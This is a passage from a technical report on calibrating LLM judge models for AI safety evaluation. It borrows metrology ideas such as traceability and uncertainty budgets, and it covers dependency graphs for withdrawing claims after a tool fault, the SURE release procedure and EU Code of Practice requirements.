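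The same method lets the company reveal one request without revealing the rest. It hashes each request with its own salt, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the company publishes only the final hash. If a journalist later asks whether the test included request 417, the company can show that request, its salt and ten of the intermediate hashes. Anyone can then recompute the final hash, while the other 999 requests stay private.

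Outsiders who can't see the full record can rely on a signed summary from an auditor. A useful summary states which files the auditor opened, whether their hashes matched, how many answers people reread, and how often they disagreed with the judge. "We reviewed the evaluation and found it satisfactory" is much less useful, because a reader can't tell whether the auditor opened the answers or only the final report. Even with a good summary, readers have to trust the auditor and can't try an analysis the auditor didn't think of. The company should let more than one auditor see the full record, and shouldn't be the only one choosing them.

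Storage is a smaller obstacle. The assistant's 1,000 answers, with the judge's replies, would take a few megabytes. Logs of AI agents can reach several gigabytes, partly because an agent's program usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds one message, a simple log stores 5,050 messages instead of 100. Inspect can now store repeated messages only once and compress the file more tightly, which UK AISI reports makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller. A company that still needs to save space should delete duplicates and screenshots before any answers.

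## Calibration and traceability in metrology, applied to AI evaluation

The company's provenance record identifies the judge that scored the March test, but not how often its verdicts were wrong. Similarly, a laboratory balance can have a serial number and a complete logbook and still show the wrong weight. Metrology, the science of measurement, addresses this problem through calibration and traceability. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012) gives the standard definitions of both terms.

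### Calibration, adjustment and uncertainty

Calibration has two steps. A laboratory first compares an instrument's readings with known values, then uses the comparison to convert later readings into results. Suppose a balance shows 100.0050 g for a weight known to be 100.0035 g, so it reads 1.5 mg too high at this weight. The laboratory doesn't adjust the balance, but subtracts the error from later readings, so a reading of 100.0070 g becomes a result of 100.0055 g.

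Adjustment changes the instrument. For example, a technician might reset the balance so that it shows 100.0035 g for the known weight. The laboratory usually has to recalibrate the balance afterwards.

Calibrating a judge model means comparing its verdicts with human labels to find its sensitivity s and false positive rate f, then correcting its reported rate with the formula given earlier. Rewriting the judge's instructions until it agrees better with the labels is adjustment, and the old values of s and f no longer apply once the instructions have changed.

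Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" in another sense. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it as the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. For example, about 90% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 90% confidence are correct. They want researchers to report a calibration score next to every main result, partly because people who use judge models rely on the judges' confidence without checking it. But even a perfectly calibrated judge can raise false alarms, so the company would still have to correct its rate for them.

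Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of a quantity's plausible values, given the available information. Metrologists often state it as a standard deviation, which they call the standard uncertainty.

### From a laboratory balance to the kilogram

The laboratory knows the true mass of its weight because somebody else calibrated it. A result has metrological traceability if a documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with an uncertainty for each calibration. The table gives invented figures for a 100 g weighing.

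| Item | What someone compared it with | Uncertainty added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard | The definition of the kilogram | 0.02 mg | 0.02 mg |
| Calibration company's weight | National standard | 0.05 mg | 0.05 mg |
| Laboratory's working weight | Calibration company's weight | 0.10 mg | 0.11 mg |
| Balance | Laboratory's working weight | 0.30 mg | 0.32 mg |

The total uncertainty grows at every link, but it is smaller than the plain sum because independent errors partly cancel out. It is the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties, a method called "adding in quadrature". The balance contributes nearly all the uncertainty here, so paying for a better national comparison would waste money.

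JCGM warns that people also use "traceability" for the history of a document or sample. The company's provenance record provides only that kind of traceability. Even full metrological traceability doesn't guarantee that a result is precise enough for its purpose or free of mistakes.

### The duty to look back

If a balance turns out to be faulty, earlier weighings may be wrong too. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) reproduces the clauses of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for these laboratories. They require a laboratory to take a defective instrument out of service and examine what the defect affected. The standard's definition of equipment includes software and reference data, so it would cover judge models and sets of human labels. *7.10 Nonconforming Work*, an unofficial copy of a later clause, adds that the laboratory must analyse the impact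 on previous results and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work.

Another standard, ISO 13485, places a similar duty on makers of medical devices, who must "assess and record the validity of previous measuring results" when equipment fails, as quoted by MedDeviceGuide. The standard has had legal force in the United States since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated" and the people responsible can face regulatory action, according to the rule in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). AABB, which sets standards for blood banks, requires organisations to check affected products even after delivery.

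These rules don't apply to the company behind the assistant, but it could adopt the same practice. If its judge passes a check against human-labelled anchors on 2 March and fails the next one on 15 June, the fault could have begun at any time in between, so every result from that period is suspect. If the company had instead checked at the start of each month, and the judge had passed on 1 April and 1 May and failed on 1 June, only the results from May would be suspect.

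| Date | Test that used the judge | Checks in March and June only | Monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The 1,000 requests | Suspect | Cleared on 1 April |
| 8 April | Requests in Spanish | Suspect | Cleared on 1 May |
| 20 May | Requests with images | Suspect | Suspect |
| 10 June | Long conversations | Suspect | Not run, because the judge is out of service |

The intermediate checks shorten the list from four results to one. But passing a check clears a result only if the check would probably have caught the fault. If each check has a 50% chance of detecting the fault, a fault already present on 12 March would go undetected in both the April and May checks a quarter of the time.

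A suspect result may still be right. PJLA's *Section 7.10 Nonconforming Work* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, suggests grading faults by their effect, from acceptable to intolerable. A fault that could move the assistant's rate from 1.1% to 1.2% is tolerable, but one that could move it above 2% isn't. The company should measure the faulty judge's error rates before anyone rewrites the judge's instructions, because it needs those rates to tell which kind of fault it has and to correct the earlier results. If it stored the assistant's answers, it can also have a sound judge rescore them.

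A balance often drifts gradually, so its error soon after a passed check is probably small. A hosted judge can change completely overnight, so its error may be as large the day after a check as it is much later. However, the company may be able to find the exact date of the change from the version names it recorded.

### An uncertainty budget for the 1.1%

An uncertainty budget lists the sources of uncertainty in a result, the size of each and how they combine. Suppose the company calibrates its judge on human-labelled answers. The judge flags 160 of 200 harmful answers (s = 0.80) and 10 of 2,000 harmless ones (f = 0.005). The corrected rate is

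p = (0.011 − 0.005) / (0.80 − 0.005) = 0.75%

The table gives the standard uncertainty that each source adds to this 0.75%. The last two figures are assumptions.

| Source | Evidence | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 11 flagged answers in 1,000 | 0.41 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 10 flags on 2,000 harmless answers | 0.20 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 160 flags on 200 harmful answers | 0.03 |
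| Variation between whole runs | Repeated tests on different days | 0.10 |
| Human label disagreement | Several panels label the same answers | 0.15 |

For the first row, the standard uncertainty of 11 in 1,000 is 0.33 points, and dividing by s − f gives 0.41 points. For the second row, the standard uncertainty of f is 0.16 points, and each point of error in f moves p by about 1.25 points.

The row for variation between runs covers only shifts that affect a whole run, such as a busy server that cuts many answers short. The assistant might also answer request 417 differently on a second try, but the sampling figure already includes that variation because the company ran each request once. Adding it to this row would count it twice.

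If the five sources are independent, the company can add them in quadrature:

√(0.41² + 0.20² + 0.03² + 0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.49

Doubling this gives an approximate 95% range of −0.2% to 1.7%. A negative rate is impossible, so a symmetrical range is a poor fit for so few harmful answers. A method that allows for the asymmetric uncertainty of small counts puts the upper end at about 1.9%, so the claim of "fewer than 2%" still holds, but narrowly. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a clearly defined decision rule for any pass-or-fail statement, so the company should decide before the test whether the estimate or the upper end of the range has to be below 2%.

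The company can also use the budget to decide where to spend money. Labelling another 2,000 harmless answers would cut the second row from 0.20 to 0.14, while labelling more harmful ones would have almost no effect. Lee and colleagues include an adaptive method for dividing the human labels between the two groups this way.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free tool that can do part of the calculation. The tool uses a random sample of human labels to correct averages, intervals and comparisons for the judge's bias, and it checks whether the sample looks representative. But because the assistant's harm rate is low, a random sample of a few hundred answers would give only a very rough estimate of how many harmful ones the judge misses.

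### What can't go into the square root

Adding in quadrature assumes that the errors are independent. If two of them are related, the formula needs a covariance term. Related errors sometimes cancel. When the company uses the same judge in March and September, an error in f shifts both rates equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. The company can therefore measure a change more precisely than its uncertainty budget for a single rate suggests.

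Unlike random error, bias shifts every result in the same direction. Suppose the judge's errors make the corrected rate 0.2 points too low. Adding 0.2 in quadrature would raise the uncertainty only from 0.49 to 0.53, although the whole range should move up by 0.2. Averaging four separate tests would halve the sampling uncertainty but leave the bias unchanged.

The company should subtract a known bias and include the correction's uncertainty in the budget, as it did with f. JCGM notes that laboratories sometimes leave a bias uncorrected and widen the uncertainty instead. This is risky for a claim with an upper limit, because a bias towards low rates always makes the product look safer.

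The budget has no row for a bias that nobody has discovered, such as the one from the mistyped token limit.

The effect of the rule for partial refusals, which can move the total from 11 to 19, doesn't belong in the square root either. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. It arises when a definition allows several true values, and no measurement can be more certain than the definition permits. The company has to choose one definition of harmful help or publish a rate for each.

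### How much checking a judge needs

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns each software tool a "tool confidence level" from 1 to 3. The level depends on whether a fault in the tool could cause or hide a safety problem, and on how likely someone is to notice the fault. The last column applies this to a judge model.

| Could a fault cause or hide harm? | Would someone notice? | Level | Example of a judge at this level |
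|---|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | 1 | It sorts transcripts for a training demonstration |
| Yes | Almost certainly | 1 | People also read every answer |
| Yes | Perhaps | 2 | People read a random sample, and the judge has monthly anchor checks |
| Yes | Probably not | 3 | Nobody reads the answers |

The company's rented judge was at level 3 in March. Reading only the 11 flagged answers wouldn't lower the level, because it would catch false alarms but not missed harm. Many judges may be in the same position. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran judge models in their automated pipelines for building and releasing software.

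A level 1 tool needs no special evidence. For a level 2 or 3 tool, the carmaker has to justify its trust, with stricter methods where a failure would be more dangerous. The carmaker can point to past use, assess how the developer built the tool, test the tool directly, or use one built to a safety standard.

Most of these options are unavailable for a hosted judge. Past use of one version is little evidence about the next, the provider is unlikely to open its development process to a customer, and judge models aren't built to a standard comparable to those for car safety. The remaining option is to test the judge directly against human labels. Having people read a random sample of the answers is often cheaper, and it lowers the level of confidence required in the judge.

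### Where the comparison with a balance breaks down

Harm has no unit, which is the most obvious objection. The highest reference in the assistant's chain is the company's written harm policy, and another company's policy may be different. But metrology has long used references that people simply agreed on. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. The World Health Organization still defines units for some hormones and vaccines by assigning a value to a reference batch. ISO/IEC 17025 accepts such references when a laboratory can't link a result to the international system of units, provided they are clearly described and suitable comparisons support them.

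AI developers could likewise agree on a dated set of answers with expert labels. An independent body would have to keep it, as Hartmann and colleagues want for the successor to Perspective API. Two companies that calibrated their judges against the same set could then compare their rates of harmful answers, though only under the definition of harm used for the labels.

A harder problem is that "harmful" is a category, not an amount. JCGM calls such a feature a nominal property and states that the uncertainty of assigning it isn't measurement uncertainty. The company can give an uncertainty for the share of harmful answers, because that share is a number, but the individual labels used to calculate it don't fit the standard definitions.

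Human labels are also less stable than metal weights. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that correcting a judge works best where the human ratings are stable. On four of its measures, the correction barely depended on which person did the rating. A simple linear correction worked well for retail conversations, where both judges' scores had correlations above 0.9 with human scores. The paper advises against assuming it will work in other domains. By the same logic, a company that calibrates its judge on fraud requests shouldn't use that calibration for questions about poisons.

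The reference items may also behave differently from real ones. In clinical chemistry, for example, a manufacturer may calibrate a blood test with dried or preserved serum. Two test methods can agree on that serum and disagree on patients' fresh blood, because the processing affects only one of them. A reference material is commutable if the relationship between the two methods' results is the same for it as for ordinary samples.

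The company can test its anchors for commutability by having its old and new judges score 200 anchors and 200 recent answers from the assistant. Suppose the new judge scores the anchors 0.4 points higher than the old one on average, but the recent answers only 0.1 points higher. Then the anchors aren't commutable, and a conversion based on them would overcorrect the recent answers' scores by 0.3 points. Zhang and Yang's anchors similarly overstated the change between the two Gemma judges.

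Lee and colleagues report that their calibration correction stays unbiased when the test answers differ from the calibration answers. This holds if only the share of harmful answers differs, but not if a new style of answer changes s and f.

In metrology, a laboratory can use a reference material for calibration or for quality control in any one measurement, but not both. If the company estimates s and f from its anchors and then checks the corrected rate on the same anchors, the check will look good whether or not the correction works on other answers. The company therefore needs a second set of anchors for the check.

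ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to prevent unintended adjustments of equipment that would invalidate their results. A laboratory can restrict access to its balance, but a company that uses a judge model hosted by another company has no such control over changes to the model.

### What metrologists propose for AI

Metrologists have started to work on AI but have not yet offered a standard method for evaluating it. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a workshop on AI and uncertainty in November 2025. The workshop's main conclusions were that the two fields need a shared terminology, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters when AI systems classify things.

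The next edition of the vocabulary may bring the most useful change for safety testing. The draft covers nominal properties in much more detail, and most of the new terms come from clinical laboratories, which often have to report a category instead of an amount. In January 2026, JCGM agreed to send the draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote.

Metrologists also disagree about basic terms. One proposal would have redefined measurement uncertainty as the "doubt" that remains about a value after measuring it. About 450 people voted on it at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. Some members of the vocabulary group later objected that the webinar hadn't presented all sides evenly. The draft keeps the old, mathematical definition.

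## Tracing a changed component to the safety claims it affects

When a judge model, dataset or classifier changes, the company behind the assistant needs to find out which results relied on it and which of the company's public claims depend on those results. It can do both with a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each component to every result it helped to produce, and from each result to every claim it supports.

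### The company's graph

Suppose the company had run five tests by the end of April, all in the same harness. For the second test, it translated its 1,000 harmful requests into Spanish, and for the third, it rewrote them in slang.

| Test | Dataset | Scored by | Classifier | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Harmful requests | Judge | On | 11 of 1,000 (1.1%) | Harmful help below 2% |
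| Spanish | Harmful requests | Judge | On | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | Harmful help below 2% |
| Slang | Harmful requests | Judge | On | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | Harmful help below 2% |
| Model alone | Harmful requests | Judge | Off | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | Harmful help below 10% even if the classifier fails |
| Harmless | Harmless requests | People | On | 15 of 1,000 refused (1.5%) | Wrongful refusals below 3% |

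The judge has arrows to four results and, through them, to two claims. The harness has arrows to all five results and, through them, to all three claims. A program can draw these arrows if the company kept a provenance record of each test.

Each arrow in the graph has to start from the exact version and part of the component that was used. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a GPT-5 score of 0.994 that was labelled "on MATH" but came from one section of a smaller test called MATH-500. If the graph linked that score to MATH as a whole, a mistake in an unrelated section would trigger a false warning about the score. Staff who see too many false warnings will start to ignore them.

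### The algorithm

1. **Record the change.** The company notes the component, its old and new versions, the dates, and whether the old version was faulty or the provider simply replaced it. It may learn of the change from the provider, its own staff or a drift test.
2. **Search the graph.** It puts the old version on a list, follows every arrow that leaves it, and adds whatever it reaches to the list. It does the same for each new item until the list has no unsearched items.
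3. **Mark what the search found as suspect,** with the date and the reason.
4. **Settle each result.** The company confirms the result, corrects it from stored data, reruns the test or withdraws the result.
5. **Reassess each claim** using the results that remain. The company can keep the claim, narrow it or withdraw it.
6. **Add the new results** with arrows from the new versions, and keep the old results in the graph with their marks.

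If the provider replaced a sound judge, the old results are still valid for the old assistant, and only comparisons between results from the two judges are suspect. So the company should enter "the September assistant is safer than the March one" as a separate claim, with arrows to it from both tests.

A fault has wider effects. Suppose the provider reports in October that the February version of its judge read only the first 300 tokens of each answer. The assistant's answers can be 500 tokens long, so the judge may have missed harmful text near the end. The search marks the main, Spanish, slang and model-alone results as suspect, along with the two claims about harmful help.

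### Dependencies that a list of test settings misses

The table suggests that the claim about wrongful refusals is unaffected, because the judge didn't score the harmless test. But the claim could be affected if the company had also used the judge to pick the harmless requests. If the judge had wrongly rejected innocent questions about medicines or locks, the test would lack the requests that the assistant is most likely to refuse by mistake, and the 1.5% would be too low. The graph would then need an arrow from the judge to that dataset.

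The search also marks the third claim as suspect when this arrow is included. The company can remove that mark within minutes, because every request in the dataset is shorter than 300 tokens, so the judge must have processed each one in full.

The safety classifier can also affect the model-alone result, even though it was off during that test. Suppose the company used the same classifier to remove harmful text from the assistant's training data. If the classifier misses instructions for making poisons, the model will have trained on them, and the classifier in the product will also let them through. The 4.0% is still correct for the 1,000 requests, but the company can no longer treat the model and the classifier as independent barriers, because both are weak against the same requests.

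Developers can deliberately make one safety component depend on another. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. An entry from October 2024 describes a plan to update its safety classifiers regularly with data from its monitoring system, its rewards program for reported weaknesses and its own test attacks. This is a sensible way to improve the classifiers, but they could pick up errors from the monitoring system. Anthropic also can't use the attacks it trained on as a fresh test of the new version.

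### Why three agreeing results may add little to one

The main, Spanish and slang test results (1.1%, 0.9% and 1.0%) support the 2% claim less strongly than they appear to. All three tests used the same judge, so one blind spot in it could have lowered all three figures.

Suppose an assistant that meets the 2% limit always passes each test, and one that exceeds it has a 10% chance of passing each test by mistake. Before testing, the company thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true. If errors on the three tests are independent, the chance that an assistant that exceeds the limit passes all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

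Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge has a blind spot that lets an unsafe assistant pass every test. To keep each test's total error at 10%, the chance of a mistaken pass without the blind spot has to be about 5.3%. The chance that an unsafe assistant passes all three tests is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

This is about 50 times the figure for independent tests. The table shows how likely the claim is to be false after different sets of passes.

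| Evidence | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| One pass | 9.1% |
| Three passes with independent errors | 0.1% |
| Three passes with the shared judge | 4.8% |
| Ten passes with the shared judge | 4.8% |
| Three passes with the shared judge and one scored by people | 0.5% |

One test scored by people adds more evidence than seven additional tests with the same judge, if the people's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Giving the judge different instructions for each test probably wouldn't make its errors independent, because judges' verdicts changed little when Alloula and colleagues rewrote the definitions.

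The company can look for this weakness before anything goes wrong. For each claim, it removes one component at a time from the graph, along with every result that depends on it, and checks what evidence remains. If it removes the judge, the 2% claim has no support. The same happens if it removes the harmful requests, because the Spanish and slang versions would repeat any gap in the original set.

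### Deciding what to do with a suspect result

The company first works out how much the fault could have changed each result. The judge processed short answers in full, so it could have missed harm only in unflagged answers longer than 300 tokens. The worst case below counts all of those answers as harmful.

| Test | Flagged | Long answers not flagged | Worst case | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
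| Main | 11 | 25 | 3.6% | 15 (1.5%) |
| Spanish | 9 | 28 | 3.7% | 23 (2.3%) |
| Slang | 10 | 22 | 3.2% | 12 (1.2%) |
| Model alone | 40 | 30 | 7.0% | Not needed |

The company can confirm the model-alone claim without regrading anything, because even in the worst case the result's 95% confidence interval ends at about 8.8%, below the 10% limit. The main result's interval already reached 1.96%, and one more harmful answer would push it past the 2% limit.

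The shift also differs between tests. Regrading added 0.4 percentage points to the main result and 1.4 to the Spanish one, perhaps because the Spanish answers were longer, so more of their text lay beyond the cut-off. If the company had regraded only the main test and added the same 0.4 points to the Spanish result, it would have estimated the Spanish result at 1.3% and kept a claim that the regraded Spanish answers contradict. The company should correct a result only by a shift that it measured on that test.

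Regrading is possible here because the fault occurred after the assistant had answered. In the formula R = A(J(H(M, D))), the company can redo J and A from stored answers. A fault in the dataset, the token limit or the classifier usually affects the answers, so the company has to run the test again, but it can correct a wrong label on a request without a new run.

The company also has to decide what the product may do in the meantime.

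| What the company finds | What happens to the result | What the product may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The worst case still meets the limit | Confirm it and publish the worst case | Continue as before |
| The worst case breaks the limit, and the stored answers are sound | Regrade them | Continue with a stricter blocking threshold |
| The worst case breaks the limit, and the fault affected the answers | Rerun the test | Continue with a stricter threshold, or switch off the affected feature if the harm could be severe |
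| The company can neither regrade nor rerun | Withdraw it | Only what the remaining evidence supports |
| The new result breaks the limit | Replace it and withdraw the claim | Restrict the affected use until a repair passes a new test |

Here, the company has to withdraw the 2% claim for Spanish and restrict Spanish use until it repairs the assistant. For English, the 1.5% rate is below the limit, but its confidence interval reaches about 2.5%. If the company wants the whole interval below 2% and the rate stays at 1.5%, it will need a test with about 3,000 requests.

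### Rerunning everything or only what changed

The selective approach took 75 new verdicts. Rerunning all five tests would take 5,000 new answers and at least 4,000 verdicts, which is practical for short conversations. A full rerun doesn't depend on the graph being complete, brings all results back to the same component versions, and may reveal faults nobody was looking for. It is often the better choice for a small set of tests that take little compute.

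Rerunning every test is harder to justify when the tests are of AI agents and take weeks, or when the studies involve human participants. The assistant that the company tested in March may also no longer be available. Rerunning sound tests also adds noise. If an assistant's true rate is 1.5%, about one in eight tests with 1,000 new requests will give a rate of 2% or more by chance. A company that reruns everything therefore needs to decide beforehand how it will combine old and new results, because otherwise it can keep whichever are more favorable.

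A company with many expensive tests can rerun the results that the search marked, plus a random sample of the unmarked ones to check whether the graph is missing links. Suppose the search leaves 100 results unmarked, but 20 of them depend on the faulty component through links that nobody recorded. A random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 20. If any sampled result changes by more than chance would explain, the company should stop trusting the graph and rerun everything.

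### SURE: release, block or escalate

Companies also need a procedure for when the assistant changes and the tools stay the same. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, ICML 2026) proposes one for language models that serve the public. It focuses on updates that raise the total safety score but bring back failures that an earlier version had suppressed.

Suppose the old assistant gives 20 harmful answers and the new one gives 15. If nine of those 15 are on requests that the old version refused, the update fixed 14 failures and introduced nine. The totals show only a net drop of five, so evaluators would have to compare the two versions request by request to find the new failures.

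Under SURE, the company compares the two versions by freezing its set of safety tests, declaring in advance which judge or judges will label the answers and how, and applying an exact paired test to the results. The outcome is "release", "block" or "escalate" (refer for further review). SURE also produces a short audit card with the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, a check of whether a different statistical test would change the outcome, and a comparison with human labels.

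Han and colleagues tried SURE on 10 pairs of old and new models with 12 single-judge set-ups, and the default paired test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since the alternatives agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons. The number of set-ups that blocked an update ranged from none of the 12 for one pair of models to 11 for another. That range partly reflects real differences between the updates, but a company using the only set-up that didn't block the update for the latter pair would have released it.

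Five people also labelled 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts. Their agreement was high, at 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Using these labels, Han and colleagues found that some judge set-ups gave stable results but little useful information. For example, a judge that calls nearly every answer harmless would be very consistent but would let almost any update through.

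Each release decision under SURE depends on the declared judge, so the company should add these decisions to its graph. If the judge later proves faulty, the search will find every update the company released based on the judge's labels.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The company behind the assistant probably isn't one of them.

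A developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The list could include conditions about the developer's evaluation tools, such as the judge model's sensitivity dropping below 0.7.

If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must update the report. The Code's examples include changes in the model or its use, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the tests' "external validity", which is how well the tests predict behaviour outside the test. The Code also mentions major improvements in testing methods and any other reason to think the assessment is materially inaccurate.

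None of these examples mentions a changed judge, harness or dataset. The mistyped token limit would be a problem of "internal validity", which the Code defines separately and doesn't list among the triggers. The general wording about inaccurate assessments would still cover it, but only after somebody had noticed the fault and judged it material.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but exempts any model whose abilities and tendencies haven't changed. A developer could therefore skip a routine update even if it had replaced every tool used to produce its results, unless it had reason to think the old results were wrong.

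The rules on changed safeguards are clearer. A signatory must review its overall safety framework if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. If a deliberate change to a model makes a new report necessary, the developer must finish the assessment and report before releasing the change. The Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version, so this rule probably covers a loosened classifier. For other triggers, the developer only has to act "within a reasonable amount of time".

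The Code supports selective rerunning, since a new assessment doesn't have to repeat earlier parts that are still appropriate. One of its rules also resembles following an arrow in the graph. A developer may do less testing on a new model if it is similar to an older model with acceptable risks. If the older model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another comparison or complete the missing tests. This rule links models rather than tools, and six months is a long time to rely on a suspect comparison.

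Developers' own frameworks also cover changes to safeguards. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers. The details may change, and Anthropic will publish updates in its regular risk reports. To check this promise, an outsider would need tests of the old and new classifiers under the same conditions, which the comparison described earlier doesn't provide.

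Changing a test can raise the question of whether a developer has complied with its own policy. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring Anthropic to update the policy too. Anthropic considered the new tasks a stronger test and later removed the ambiguity.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The new version could require OpenAI to reopen a decision whenever a judge or harness used in that decision proves faulty.

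### When drift has no recorded cause

A search for affected claims can follow only recorded dependencies. Outsiders have few records to work with. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields in their reporting format. A company has better records of its own tools, but it may not know that the provider of its judge model has changed a filter, or that a former employee used the judge to label a dataset.

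The company therefore also has to start a search when results for its anchors or reference model drift and no recorded change explains the drift. In the earlier example, the reference model's harmful answers rose from 80 to 110, and the new judge accounted for only about five of the extra 30. Until the company explains the remaining 25 or so, it should treat every result since the last good check as suspect.

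The company can find the cause by restoring old components in groups. Suppose eight settings and components might be responsible. The company restores four of them to their March versions and runs the reference model again. If the count falls back, the cause is among those four; otherwise it is among the other four. Halving the group each time identifies the cause in three runs, provided that only one change is responsible and the company kept the old versions. If two changes interact, the company will have to test combinations.

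After finding the component, the company adds it to the graph with arrows to every result that used it, and runs the search again from there. The new search may reach claims that the company had considered unaffected, including some it has already repeated to customers or regulators.
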